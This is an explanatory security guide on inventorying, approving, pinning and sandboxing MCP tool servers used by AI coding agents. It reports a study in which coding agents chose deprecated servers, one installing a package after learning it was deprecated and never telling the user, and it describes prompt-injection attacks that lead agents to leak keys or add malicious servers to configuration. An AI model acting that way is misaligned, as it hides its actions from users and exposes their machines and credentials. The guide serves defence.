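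The software name and version in a `server/discover` reply are self-reported, and the Model Context Protocol advises clients not to rely on them for security decisions. Qualys also advises operators to remove detailed identity information from replies, because it helps attackers. An organisation that follows this advice must get version numbers from package files, container images or deployment records.

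Three more fields are worth adding: each server's authentication method, which Padilla's scanner recorded; the date the server was first discovered; and the sources that found it, which the coverage estimate below requires. StepSecurity's inventory also shows which clients are configured to use each server, so a security team can tell whose work will stop if it removes one.

Saving a fingerprint of the tool list (a short code computed from the list's contents) makes later changes easy to detect. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gave tool lists a consistent order, so reordering shouldn't cause false alarms on newer servers. For older servers, the inventory program should sort the list before computing the fingerprint. It should also use the same account each time, because a server may show different tools to different callers.

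### Comparing the inventory with what is running

The NSA recommends scanning regularly and reporting the differences between scans, because MCP servers may change ports. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any that are not listed. The same comparison works for tool servers. Neither document sets an interval for these checks.

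When a scan finds an unregistered server, the security team first has to find its owner and learn whether the server is a forgotten experiment or part of a working service. Qualys puts this step before any technical repair. Blocking the server immediately may be right if it gives strangers shell access, but could interrupt a business process if it does routine work.

The team should also check any registered server that no longer responds. Its owner may have shut it down or moved it, or the scan may have failed. The team should keep the entry until it knows the cause, because the server's database account and keys can still work after the server is gone. If the owner has retired the server, the team should revoke those credentials before closing the entry.

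Matching old entries to new results is hard when addresses change. The tool list alone is not a reliable identifier, because Censys found many services with identical tools. Combining the host, software name, tools and owner works better. Without careful matching, one server that moves twice can look like three servers, two of which have disappeared.

### Estimating how many servers are missing

Comparing two discovery sources can give a rough estimate of how many servers both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

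Suppose a network scan finds 40 servers and endpoint data finds 60, with 24 servers in both. Together they have found 40 + 60 − 24 = 76 different servers. The endpoint data includes 24 of the scan's 40, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all the company's servers, then its 60 servers are 60% of the total:

```text
estimated total = 40 × 60 / 24 = 100
```

About 24 servers would therefore be missing from both sources. This estimate is imprecise because only 24 servers appear in both. Even if every assumption holds, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of servers runs from roughly 80 to 120.

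The method assumes that the set of servers stays the same while both sources collect data, that the team matches duplicates correctly, and that appearing in one source does not change a server's chance of appearing in the other. The last assumption often fails for tool servers.

The estimate is too low if both sources miss the same kind of server. For example, if another 20 servers run in a cloud account with no scanning or endpoint software, the true total is 120, but the calculation still gives 100.

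The estimate is too high if each source mainly finds what the other misses. A network scan can't find stdio servers, while endpoint data includes many of them. Suppose all 36 servers that appear only in the endpoint data use stdio. For network servers alone, the scan found 40 and the endpoint data included 24, all of which the scan also found. The estimate becomes 40 × 24 / 24 = 40, which suggests that the scan found every network server. The company has at least 76 servers, but these two sources can't show how many more stdio servers exist.

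It is therefore better to estimate network and stdio servers separately. For stdio servers, the most useful figure may be the share of laptops that report endpoint data. If a fifth of them don't, the inventory has a known gap that can't be reliably filled by extrapolating from the other laptops.

### How often to scan

Some servers disappear before the next scan. Padilla confirmed 464 public MCP servers on 21 July 2026. Three days later, he could no longer confirm 193 of them (41.6%). He attributes this to temporary test deployments, restarts on shared hosting services and laptops that go offline.

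A simple model turns this figure into a scanning schedule. It assumes that servers disappear at a constant rate, whatever their age. If 58.4% remain after three days, the mean life L follows from the formula for exponential decay:

```text
e^(−3/L) = 0.584
L = −3 / ln(0.584) ≈ 5.6 days
```

Suppose also that new servers start at random times and that each scan finds every server running at that moment. With T days between scans, the share of new servers that survive until the next one is:

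```text
share found = (L/T) × (1 − e^(−T/L))
```

The table gives the results and a second calculation for the 41 servers Padilla rated critical, which offered shell access without authentication. Only 9 of them disappeared in the three days, which implies a mean lifetime of about 12 days.

| Time between scans | All servers (mean life 5.6 days) | Critical servers (mean life 12.1 days) |
|---|---|---|
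| 1 day | 92% | 96% |
| 7 days | 57% | 76% |
| 30 days | 19% | 37% |

These percentages apply to newly started servers. A server that runs for a year will appear in monthly scans too, if the scanner can reach it.

Padilla's figure probably overstates how quickly servers shut down. A server that moved to another address counts as gone, and so does one whose owner added a login, because his scanner confirmed only servers that answered without credentials. The second scan found only 25 new servers. In a stable population, about as many should have appeared as disappeared, so some of the 193 may still have been running when the scan failed to confirm them. But a single scan tends to miss servers that last only a few hours, so if a company has many of those, even daily scans will find less than 92% of the servers its staff start.

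Company servers may also last much longer than public ones. Server B might run for years, though a developer's test server might last only an afternoon. An organisation can replace Padilla's figure with its own once its inventory has a few months of first-seen and last-seen dates. Until then, daily scans are a sensible default for network servers because the test takes only a few small requests per service. For servers that last only hours, process records and cloud creation logs are more reliable because they capture each start as it happens.

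## Deciding which servers may be installed

A company uses an approval procedure to decide which tool servers in its inventory may stay and which new ones may be installed. Without such a procedure, each developer decides alone. Often the coding agent decides instead, because a developer who asks for "a GitHub server" leaves the agent to choose the package.

### From request to approval

The table below combines government advice with ordinary practice for open-source software. It applies to server A, the file server on the developer's laptop.

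| Step | What the reviewer does | Result for server A |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Records who needs the server, for which task and with which data | A developer wants an agent to edit one project's files |
| Publisher and maintenance | Confirms who publishes the package and whether they still fix flaws | Active project; its repository links to this exact package |
| Code review | Reads or scans the code and checks the findings by hand | No serious flaw |
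| Tools and permissions | Compares the tools with the task | Access to one project folder only |
| Version | Records the exact version under review | `file-server@2.3.1` |
| Owner | Names one person who answers for the server | The developer's team lead |
| Review date | Sets the day on which the approval lapses | 5 June 2027 |

The publisher check guards against imitations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers publish malicious tools under legitimate or similar names. The NSA describes software that looked up tool names in public registries and loaded an attacker's code because two tools had similar names. The approval should therefore record the full package name and publisher, since a short label such as "github" could refer to many programs.

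The NSA also asks organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers. A server's popularity cannot replace that review. *Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan's census of the public MCP registry, found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of problems a scanner found in its code. Among servers of equal size and age, popular ones had fewer serious findings, but popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger ones had more. Projects updated in the past 180 days did no better than the rest, while archived ones had about 1.5 times the odds of a serious finding. Maintenance still matters for approval because an unmaintained project is unlikely to fix flaws discovered later.

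A scanner can shorten the code review for some flaws. Kraishan checked by hand 42 of the scanner's warnings for each type of flaw. Of the warnings about dependencies without a fixed version (unpinned dependencies), 39 were correct. Only 7 of the warnings about command injection, a flaw that lets a caller's text run as a shell command, were correct. A company can let a scanner reject unpinned dependencies automatically, but a person should check each command-injection warning before the company refuses a server over it.

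The reviewer also has to read the tool descriptions, because the model will read them. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers it covered, so obvious attacks of this sort must be rare in the public registry. The scanner could still miss a disguised instruction, because it searches for known patterns. A description can also mislead without containing an attack. The six agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

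Servers B and C go through the same steps with different results. Server B has no outside publisher, so the code review matters most, and its lack of authentication should delay its approval. For server C, approving the address approves every tool behind it, unless the reviewer also lists those tools.

### Servers that coding agents choose

Reviewers can check only the servers that somebody submits, but coding agents also install servers that nobody submitted. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that security researchers at Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the package name apparently came from the model's training. In the other 2%, the user had named the package. Glow Labs calls this pattern MCPhantom and observed it in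 products including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs studied only sessions that involved a deprecated server, so the 98% figure does not measure how often agents choose one. The figure could be the same whether such sessions are one in three or one in ten thousand. The deprecated packages it counted were downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, which shows that they are still in circulation, although automated builds inflate that number.

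In one session, the user asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent picked an old Anthropic reference server from an archived repository. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in Anthropic's old reference servers, and none has a CVE number or a patch. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Through prompt injection, an attacker can make the agent start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The developer's earlier permission to browse the web covers the call, so the coding agent's software lets it through. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and won't fix it. Zorz reports no known attacks that use the flaw.

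Ordinary security tools are likely to miss these installs. The install looks like routine use of npm to monitoring software on the laptop. `npx` runs the package without adding it to the project's dependencies, so dependency scanners have no file to read. They also have no CVE number to match. Telling the agent to look the package up first is also unreliable. In one session, the agent did so, received a reply that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user.

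Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that the makers of coding agents could refuse deprecated servers, but this would work only if every maker did it. He thinks the cost makes AI companies unlikely to update their models to remove the old names. An organisation can refuse every server it has not approved without waiting for either change.

### Approved lists and internal registries

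An approved list is a rule the client applies before it starts or contacts a server. An internal registry is a catalogue where employees find the servers their company offers. The NSA recommends adding reviewed servers to an internal registry. This gives employees, and the agents they instruct, an alternative to the public registries.

The approved list and the registry can disagree about a server. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* says that its code editor, VS Code, has followed the approved list in that case since version 1.145. A server on the list can run even if it isn't in the registry, and VS Code blocks a server that is only in the registry.

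A registry on its own is a weak barrier. GitHub lets companies restrict its coding assistant, Copilot, to servers in the company's registry. But according to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, Copilot checks only the server's name or ID, and a user can get around the check by editing a configuration file. Microsoft also warns that if VS Code starts without a saved copy of the registry policy and can't fetch one, the policy doesn't restrict MCP at all. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends putting the approved list in a managed settings file, which users can't override.

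### How the main clients enforce a list

Claude Code and the Copilot clients use the same names for their lists, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`. These settings would approve servers A and B in Claude Code:

```json
{"allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
 "allowedMcpServers": [
   {"serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "file-server@2.3.1"]},
   {"serverUrl": "http://tickets.internal:8080/mcp"}]}
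```

Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains that a command must match the approved command exactly, with the same arguments in the same order. The developer's current entry for server A doesn't specify a version, so Claude Code would block the server until the developer changed the entry to the approved command.

Without the first line, Claude Code adds the lists in users' own settings to the company's list, so a user could approve any server. By contrast, GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* states that when several sources define a list for Copilot, a server must satisfy every list.

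Entries can also identify a server by name, but Anthropic and GitHub both warn that this isn't a security control. Users choose the names and can call any server `github`. In Claude Code and VS Code, once the list contains a command entry, every local server must match a command. URL entries have the same effect for remote servers.

Claude Code has a stricter option, a file named `managed-mcp.json` that gives every user a fixed set of servers and blocks almost all others. A milder setting, `managedMcpServers`, supplies remote servers alongside any that users add. It accepts only addresses that use an encrypted connection, so the company would have to add encryption to server B before supplying it this way.

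Copilot's MCP allowlists became generally available in August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) names the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code as the clients that enforce them. The client blocks a server if the server's configuration is malformed or the client can't verify it.

In the code editor Cursor, only customers on the Enterprise plan can restrict which servers their teams use. In a dashboard, administrators enter each approved server's command or URL and can limit the server's tools and network access. The file setting `mcpAllowlist`, which is easy to confuse with these server restrictions, controls which tools run automatically. The entry `*:*` in that setting covers every tool on every server.

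On Windows, administrators can deliver these settings to Claude Code and VS Code through Group Policy or Microsoft Intune. Group Policy can also turn off MCP in VS Code entirely. Tenable's *1.1.1 (L2) Ensure 'ChatMCP' is set to 'Disabled'* recommends this because third-party servers may disclose information to whoever runs them. The rule is simple to enforce, but it would also block the company's own server B.

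### Where enforcement stops

Each client leaves some servers or settings outside its list.

| Client | What the approved list misses |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Connectors that the desktop app delivers to its own sessions; a server's environment variables |
| VS Code | Claude and Codex sessions, if an administrator permits them |
| Copilot in the cloud | Servers that a repository's custom agent profile defines |
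| Cursor | Teams without the Enterprise plan |

Claude Code checks a server's command and arguments but not its environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. Anthropic notes that some of these variables change what Node, the program that runs JavaScript servers, loads at startup. An approved command could therefore run code that nobody reviewed. Defining the server in `managed-mcp.json` prevents this because the administrator sets the variables there.

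VS Code disables Claude and Codex sessions by default when Copilot's managed settings apply. Since version 1.147, administrators can permit them, but the sessions then run without Copilot's MCP controls.

Lists of blocked servers also have gaps. In Claude Code, an entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` blocks only the standard port, 443, so a server on port 8443 of the same machine would still load. In Copilot, block entries don't apply to GitHub's built-in servers. A list of blocked servers is useful for making exceptions to an approved list, but it is a poor replacement for one.

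Every list applies only to its own client. A developer, or an agent with shell access, can still run `npx` in a terminal, and the list has no effect on clients the company doesn't manage. A company can stop the download itself by making laptops fetch packages from an internal mirror that holds only reviewed ones and blocking direct access to the public registry.

Administrators should test the rules in each client their staff use. Microsoft advises trying one approved workflow and one harmless operation that the policy should block, because a machine can receive a setting that some types of session don't enforce.

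### Why a name is too little to approve

A server can change completely while its name stays the same. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan measured how often entries in the public registry change. The census covered all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, of which 8,900 had more than one published version.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
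| Silent change: same identifiers, different meaning or destination | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host under the same name | 370 | 4.2% |

If a company approved 40 such servers by name and they matched the average, about 16 would have a silent change somewhere in their published history, and one or two would have moved to another host. The registry's records covered less than a year.

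Most of these changes are probably harmless. Many of the silent ones are rewritten descriptions, which may only correct a spelling mistake, and Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The census also can't detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A server could add a tool that deletes records, and its registry entry would stay the same.

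Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that when a user reviews a server at installation, it has typically already changed that same day. This probably overstates the problem for companies, since many publishers correct a new entry within hours, and a company may not consider the server until months later.

A reviewer can treat silent changes in a server's version history as a warning sign, and checking for them takes only minutes. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in their code. The changes may not have caused the flaws, since careless maintenance could explain both.

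### What pinning can and cannot do

Pinning means approving one exact version, file, address or description and refusing any other. Who runs a server determines how much of it a company can pin.

| What the company pins | Package on its own machines | Remote server at another company |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Keeps the release that the reviewer read | Gives no control, because the operator decides what runs |
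| Hash | Reveals any change in the files | Can't be computed, because the customer never receives the files |
| Address | Not needed for a stdio server | Prevents an unnoticed move to another host |
| Tool descriptions | Reveals new or altered tools | Reveals new or altered tools, but not new code behind them |

For server A, the version number is the main safeguard. npm doesn't let a publisher replace the contents of a published version, so `file-server@2.3.1` always refers to the same package. However, `npx` may fetch newer releases of the packages it depends on. GitHub's sample list approves `@playwright/mcp@latest`, and Anthropic's approves a file server with no version. Administrators who copy these entries approve releases that nobody has reviewed yet.

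The clients' lists compare the text of a command and don't check the hash, or fingerprint, of the file it runs. An entry for `python /usr/local/bin/approved-server.py` therefore still matches after somebody rewrites that file. One solution is to run the server from a container image, which bundles a program with its dependencies, and to include the image's hash in the approved command. The client's exact-match rule then requires that hash, and the container software rejects any image that doesn't match it.

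With a remote server, the company can pin only what is visible from outside. Pinning the address stops the client from following the registry entry to a new host. It doesn't protect the client if the operator moves to another domain, lets the old one expire, and someone else registers it.

A fingerprint of the tool descriptions has to be compared with the approved one at every connection, which the clients' approved lists don't do. In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, so a check only at approval would have passed it. Even an unchanged description proves little about what a remote server does, since its operator could start copying every query to another company without changing the description.

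Approving a remote server means trusting its operator for as long as the approval lasts. The company can limit the damage the operator could do by giving the server a credential with limited permissions, or avoid relying on the operator by running the software itself. The NSA recommends running servers locally when possible.

Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. If version 2.3.2 of the file server fixes a vulnerability, nobody gets the fix until the owner approves it and changes the list. Security updates need a faster approval route than requests for new servers, or the company will keep running vulnerable software.

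### Whether strict approval backfires

Strict approval may drive developers to install servers without permission. A developer who waits three weeks for an answer can connect a server through a personal account or an unmanaged client, where the company has no list of installed servers and perhaps no logs. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Relying on written rules alone also has problems. In *Team managed MCP servers*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one person reports that their company has clear policies but that enforcing them inside Cursor is "next to impossible". This is a single anecdote, but the MCPhantom sessions also suggest that written rules are not enough. In nearly all of those sessions, the user hadn't asked for the deprecated package by name and the agent had apparently supplied it. A written policy would not have helped, because the user may not have known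 which package the agent chose. Blocking that package hardly affects the user if an approved server does the same job.

The risk of driving people away depends largely on how the company runs the procedure. It can supply common servers in advance, so most people never need to file a request, and make exceptions for teams that need them. Copilot supports separate lists for each team, but the settings that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's servers apply to everyone in the organisation. To set different rules for different groups in Claude Code, a company has to deliver them through its device management software.

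When a new rule blocks a server that someone already uses, Claude Code removes the server from the list without a warning. The user may mistake this for a fault and look for a way around it. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users which servers a new restriction will block.

A company can check whether the objection applies to it by comparing the number of unapproved servers in its inventory before and after the rules take effect, and by measuring how long requests wait. If unapproved servers increase while requests pile up, the company should speed up its reviews before it considers loosening the list.

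## Running a server on the user's own machine

Many approved servers run on the user's laptop. The client can connect to a local server over stdio, a Unix domain socket or HTTP on a loopback address, and the choice determines who else can connect.

| Connection | Who can connect | What still needs authentication |
|---|---|---|
| stdio | Only the client that started the server | Nothing between client and server |
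| Unix domain socket | Programs running under accounts that the socket's permissions allow | Callers, if programs under one account should have different rights |
| HTTP on 127.0.0.1 | Every program and user account on the machine, and web pages through the browser | Every request |

The Model Context Protocol's security best practices recommend stdio for local servers because it allows only the client to access the server. The server still needs credentials for any outside service it calls.

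A Unix domain socket is a connection point that appears as a file on disk. File permissions control which accounts can open it, and web pages can't open it. The socket is a custom transport under the Model Context Protocol, so it works only if both the client and the server support it.

Using HTTP on a loopback address exposes a local server to the most callers. If the server has to use HTTP, the best practices page recommends restricting access, for example by requiring a token.

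### Binding to 0.0.0.0

Suppose a developer on the support team starts a copy of server B on a laptop to test a change. If the server binds to 0.0.0.0 instead of the loopback address, it accepts connections through every network the laptop joins, including hotel Wi-Fi. Server B requires no credentials, so another hotel guest could edit customer tickets unless the laptop's firewall blocks the connection. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists network binding and isolation failures as a separate threat category.

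Developers can easily expose a server to the network by accident when they run it in a container. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so the server usually has to bind to 0.0.0.0 before the laptop can reach it. The exposure then depends on how the developer publishes the port. Docker's option `-p 8080:8080` opens it on all the laptop's networks by default, while `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:8080` opens it only on the loopback address.

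These commands list the ports on which programs are listening:

| System | Command |
|---|---|
| Linux | `sudo ss -ltnp` |
| macOS | `sudo lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN` |
| Windows (PowerShell) | `Get-NetTCPConnection -State Listen` |

Shortened, the Linux output might look like this:

```text
Local Address:Port    Process
127.0.0.1:6274        node
0.0.0.0:8080          python
[::]:9000             node
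```

Only the first program is limited to the laptop. The second accepts connections on every IPv4 network. The third does the same for IPv6, the newer address system, and often for IPv4 too. On a Mac, an asterisk in place of the address also means every network. Sending a request from another machine shows whether a firewall blocks the port. Any reply, even an error message, means the server is reachable.

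### How a web page reaches a loopback server

A browser runs on the same machine as the local server, so it can connect to loopback addresses. Browsers normally prevent a script on one website from reading another site's replies. They also ask the other server for permission before sending it a JSON request like those MCP uses. An attacker can get around both protections with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the local server as part of the attacker's own site:

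1. The developer visits `http://attacker.example:8080`. DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, returns the address of the attacker's machine, and the browser loads a page with a script.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that `attacker.example` points to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script sends a request to `http://attacker.example:8080/mcp`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the copy of server B on the laptop.
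4. The name and port are the same as before, so the browser lets the script read the reply.

The script can now list server B's tools and call them. A network firewall can't block these requests, because they never leave the laptop. However, they still carry the attacker's name in two headers:

```text
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: attacker.example:8080
Origin: http://attacker.example:8080
```

The `Host` header contains the name the browser used to reach the server, and `Origin` identifies the site whose script sent the request. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate `Origin` on all incoming connections and to respond with status 403 (Forbidden) if it is present and invalid. Programs other than browsers usually omit this header, so a server that required it would reject many ordinary clients. The server should compare `Origin` with a fixed list of permitted sites rather than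 with `Host`, since both headers contain the attacker's domain name here.

A local server should check the `Host` header, although the transport specification doesn't mention this. Browsers omit `Origin` when a page sends a GET request to its own site, and after DNS rebinding the browser treats the local server as that site. The current MCP endpoint accepts only POST requests, which carry `Origin`, but older versions also used GET. A server that accepts only `localhost:8080` and `127.0.0.1:8080` as `Host` values would reject the rebound request whether it used GET or POST.

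A token is a random secret that the client includes in each request. It stops the attacker's script, which doesn't know the secret, and it also stops callers that the header checks can't:

| Caller | `Origin` and `Host` checks | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Web page using DNS rebinding | Block it | Blocks it |
| Another program on the laptop | Don't block it, because it can set any headers | Blocks it unless it can read the token |
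| Another machine, if the server binds to 0.0.0.0 | Don't block it, for the same reason | Blocks it |

### The MCP Inspector flaw

CVE-2025-49596 is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a local program that relied on its address for protection. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes a web interface where developers test a server and a proxy that connects the interface to that server. The proxy could also start a stdio server, so the requests it accepted could include a command to run.

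According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), MCP Inspector versions below 0.14.1 had no authentication between the interface and the proxy, so the proxy would start a command for anyone who could send it a request. Lumelsky reported the code execution and DNS rebinding to Anthropic (*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, 2025). The attack began when a developer visited a malicious website while the Inspector was running. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

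Zealynx's *CVE-2025-49596* explains that version 0.14.1 added authentication to the proxy. The server under test might have used stdio and opened no port of its own, but the proxy had let web pages start it, or any other program, over HTTP. A security team that finds a local proxy should therefore check who can send requests to it, even if every server behind it uses stdio.

A token doesn't remove all the risk. The best practices page describes an attack in which malicious code runs inside the proxy's own web interface, reads the token there and sends authenticated requests. The page recommends sandboxing the processes a proxy starts, logging all stdio use and requiring further authorisation for dangerous commands.

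### What local transport leaves open

Server A runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the developer's login keys even though its job is to edit one project. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server can run any code once someone starts it, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

Prompt injection still works against a local server, because the agent passes the attacker's instructions to it. Suppose a coding agent reads an open-source library's documentation, which contains a hidden instruction to fetch the developer's keys. The model requests the key file from the local server, which returns it. If the agent also has a tool that can contact the internet, the model can send the keys to the attacker. Authentication wouldn't prevent this, because the requests come from the authorized client.

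An attacker can also target the client's configuration. An entry for a stdio server is a command that the client runs, so anyone who can change the entry can run a program on the laptop. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes such an attack on the code editor Windsurf, tracked as CVE-2026-30615. The user copies a prompt from the attacker's website. When Windsurf's agent fetches the site, it receives different content containing a malicious instruction. The agent adds a server to the configuration file, and Windsurf runs the new entry's command without asking the user.

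OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists all versions of Windsurf as affected, but AI Shield Daily (2026) reports a patch in versions after 1.9544.26, so organisations that use Windsurf should confirm the fix with the vendor. OX also found that Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot would make the same kind of change, but only after the user approved an edit to the file. That approval gives limited protection because the user may not know what the edit contains.

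The best practices page requires clients that let users add a local server with one click to show the whole command, identify it as potentially dangerous, and get the user's explicit approval before running anything. Cantina, a security company, recommends monitoring MCP configuration files and the programs that AI clients start, and preventing agents from changing MCP configuration without approval.

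A remote server can also attack a laptop. mcp-remote is a small program that lets stdio-only clients use a server on another machine. When that server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page to open in the browser. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* reports that versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed this address to the operating system's shell, which could treat part of it as a command. A malicious server could therefore run programs on the laptop of anyone who connected to it.

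The flaw is CVE-2025-6514. The security company JFrog disclosed it with a severity score of 9.6, and people had downloaded the package more than 437,000 times. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not help, because the laptop makes the connection. The best practices page now forbids clients to open addresses through a shell. Clients must accept only `http` and `https` addresses, and may use unencrypted `http` only for loopback addresses during development.

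### The dispute over stdio

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that many of these flaws have a common cause in the protocol's official development kits. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* shows that the kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start a working MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports running commands on six live platforms and getting a harmless test server into 9 of 11 MCP registries. Several of the vulnerable products were agent servers that let users add tool servers through a web page. LangFlow, an agent builder, gave a session token to anyone who asked, so a stranger could add a stdio server with any command. OX found 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. Letta, an agent platform, offered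 only remote servers on its web page, but its backend also accepted stdio commands in a modified request.

These demonstrations are much stronger evidence than the totals in OX's title. The 150 million figure is a count of downloads, and the 200,000 is an upper estimate of vulnerable installations. A program with the same code is exploitable only if an attacker has a way to set the command. If only the laptop's owner can edit the configuration, the kit just runs the command the owner chose.

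OX proposed several changes, including having the kits run only commands from a predefined list, or refuse commands built from user input unless the developer turned on a setting marked as dangerous. Anthropic declined, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes its reply that "this design does represent a secure default". OX reports that Anthropic considers it the developer's job to check input before it reaches the command. The developers of two widely used MCP libraries, LangChain and FastMCP, took similar positions. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic did add a warning to its security documentation to use stdio adapters with caution.

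The protocol's maintainers defend the same boundary in their security policy. When a client starts a server over stdio, both may have the same rights on the machine, and the kit doesn't protect either from the other. The policy excludes reports in which the client or server can only crash or overload the other, but covers flaws that an attacker can reach through a remote transport or use to escape a sandbox. Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes from 31 March 2026, which describe stdio as "arbitrary local binary execution". Both sides therefore agree on how stdio behaves, but disagree about who should keep untrusted input away from it.

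The maintainers are right that a program for starting local servers has to be able to start programs, and a general list of safe commands would be hard to write. The agent builder Flowise had permitted only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got past these checks with `npx -c`, which makes the permitted program `npx` run any other command. A list of permitted program names inside the kits would have the same weakness, although OX presents the bypass as proof that application developers can't solve the problem alone.

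OX's proposed warning setting is harder to dismiss. It wouldn't stop a careless developer, but it would make the danger visible in the code and easy for a reviewer to search for. The main drawback is that existing programs that build commands from user input would have to be changed.

An organisation can let users choose from approved servers and store the commands where users can't edit them, without waiting for either side to change its position. Claude Code's approved list would reject the `npx -c` command in the Flowise case because the arguments wouldn't match. Programs the organisation builds itself need a separate check. Cantina suggests searching their code for functions that start stdio servers, such as `StdioServerParameters`, and tracing where each command comes from.

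### Sandboxing server A

A sandbox limits what a program can do even if its code is malicious. The best practices page recommends starting local servers with minimal access to files and the network, and adding access to particular folders only when needed. The NSA names AppContainer for Windows, and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux for Linux. Seccomp restricts the requests a program can make to the operating system, while AppArmor and SELinux can restrict which files it opens.

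A container is a practical choice for server A because it works similarly on Windows, macOS and Linux. The client's configuration could start it like this, with the image's full hash in place of the dots:

```json
{"mcpServers": {"files": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "--rm", "-i",
    "--network", "none",
    "--read-only",
    "--cap-drop", "ALL",
    "--mount", "type=bind,src=/work/shop,dst=/project",
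    "registry.internal/file-server@sha256:...",
    "/project"]}}}
```

`-i` keeps standard input open, so stdio works as before. `--network none` removes network access, which a file server doesn't need. `--read-only` prevents changes to the container's own files, and `--cap-drop ALL` removes special system privileges. `--mount` makes one project folder available, but the developer's home folder, with its login keys, is not visible inside the container. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* calls these file and network limits "non-negotiable", along with passing the server only the environment variables it needs.

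The operating system or the container software should enforce the limit on folders. Server A may have its own setting for permitted folders, but the server's code enforces that setting, so a flaw in the code could defeat it. With a container, the command includes the folder, so developers with projects in different places would need different entries on the approved list. A standard project location such as `/work/shop` avoids this.

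The container still leaves several routes to harm:

- **Files in the project.** A compromised server can change a build script that the developer later runs outside the container with full rights. It could also add a tool server to an MCP configuration file stored in the project. If the agent only needs to read the code, adding `readonly` to the mount prevents both. Otherwise, the developer should review the changes before running anything.
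- **The agent's own tools.** Many coding agents have a built-in shell that runs outside server A's container. An injected instruction can use that shell to read the login keys directly, so the agent needs its own sandbox.
- **Data returned to the model.** The container can't control what happens to file contents after server A sends them to the client. Another tool could send them elsewhere.

Some local servers need internet access to work, so the organisation has to limit which outside addresses those servers can contact instead of turning off their network access.

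### Private data and central control

The NSA advises organisations to always prefer a local server when processing private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. A local server avoids sending the data to another company to run the tool. But the client still passes the tool's results to the model, and if the model runs in a provider's cloud, those results leave the user's machine. The organisation therefore has to approve the model provider for the same data.

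Servers are also harder to manage when they run on laptops. If 300 developers each run the same server, a security fix has to reach 300 laptops, some of which may be switched off. The security team depends on endpoint software to confirm that each machine is running the new version. A shared server needs one upgrade and has one set of logs, but a flaw in it can expose every user's data at once.

The NSA doesn't define "local instance", and its sheet also recommends that organisations maintain servers locally and make them available for internal use. A server on the company's own network may therefore satisfy the advice. That would suit server B, whose ticket data is already in a central database. Putting a copy of the server on each support employee's laptop would put the database password on every one of those laptops without making the tickets more private.

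Server A is different because the files it edits are on the laptop. It should stay there, in its container, and the company's device management software should deliver its configuration and updates. If the company can't manage those laptops, it can move the development work to virtual machines that it controls and run server A there.

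## Restricting a server to an internal network

Server B is already on the company network, but every machine there can connect to it without logging in. The company restricts it by limiting which machines can reach the server and which addresses the server can contact.

### Five steps for server B

The company first binds Server B to its machine's private address instead of 0.0.0.0. The machine, `tickets-01`, uses 10.20.6.14, which is in a range that internet routers don't send traffic to. Every laptop and printer in the company can still connect to the server, but outsiders can no longer connect directly unless an administrator forwards a port from a public address.

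The company next adds a firewall rule that allows traffic to the server from permitted clients and drops the rest. Laptops change address as people move between offices, so the company first has to give the support staff a fixed range of addresses. It can do this through its VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection into the company network.

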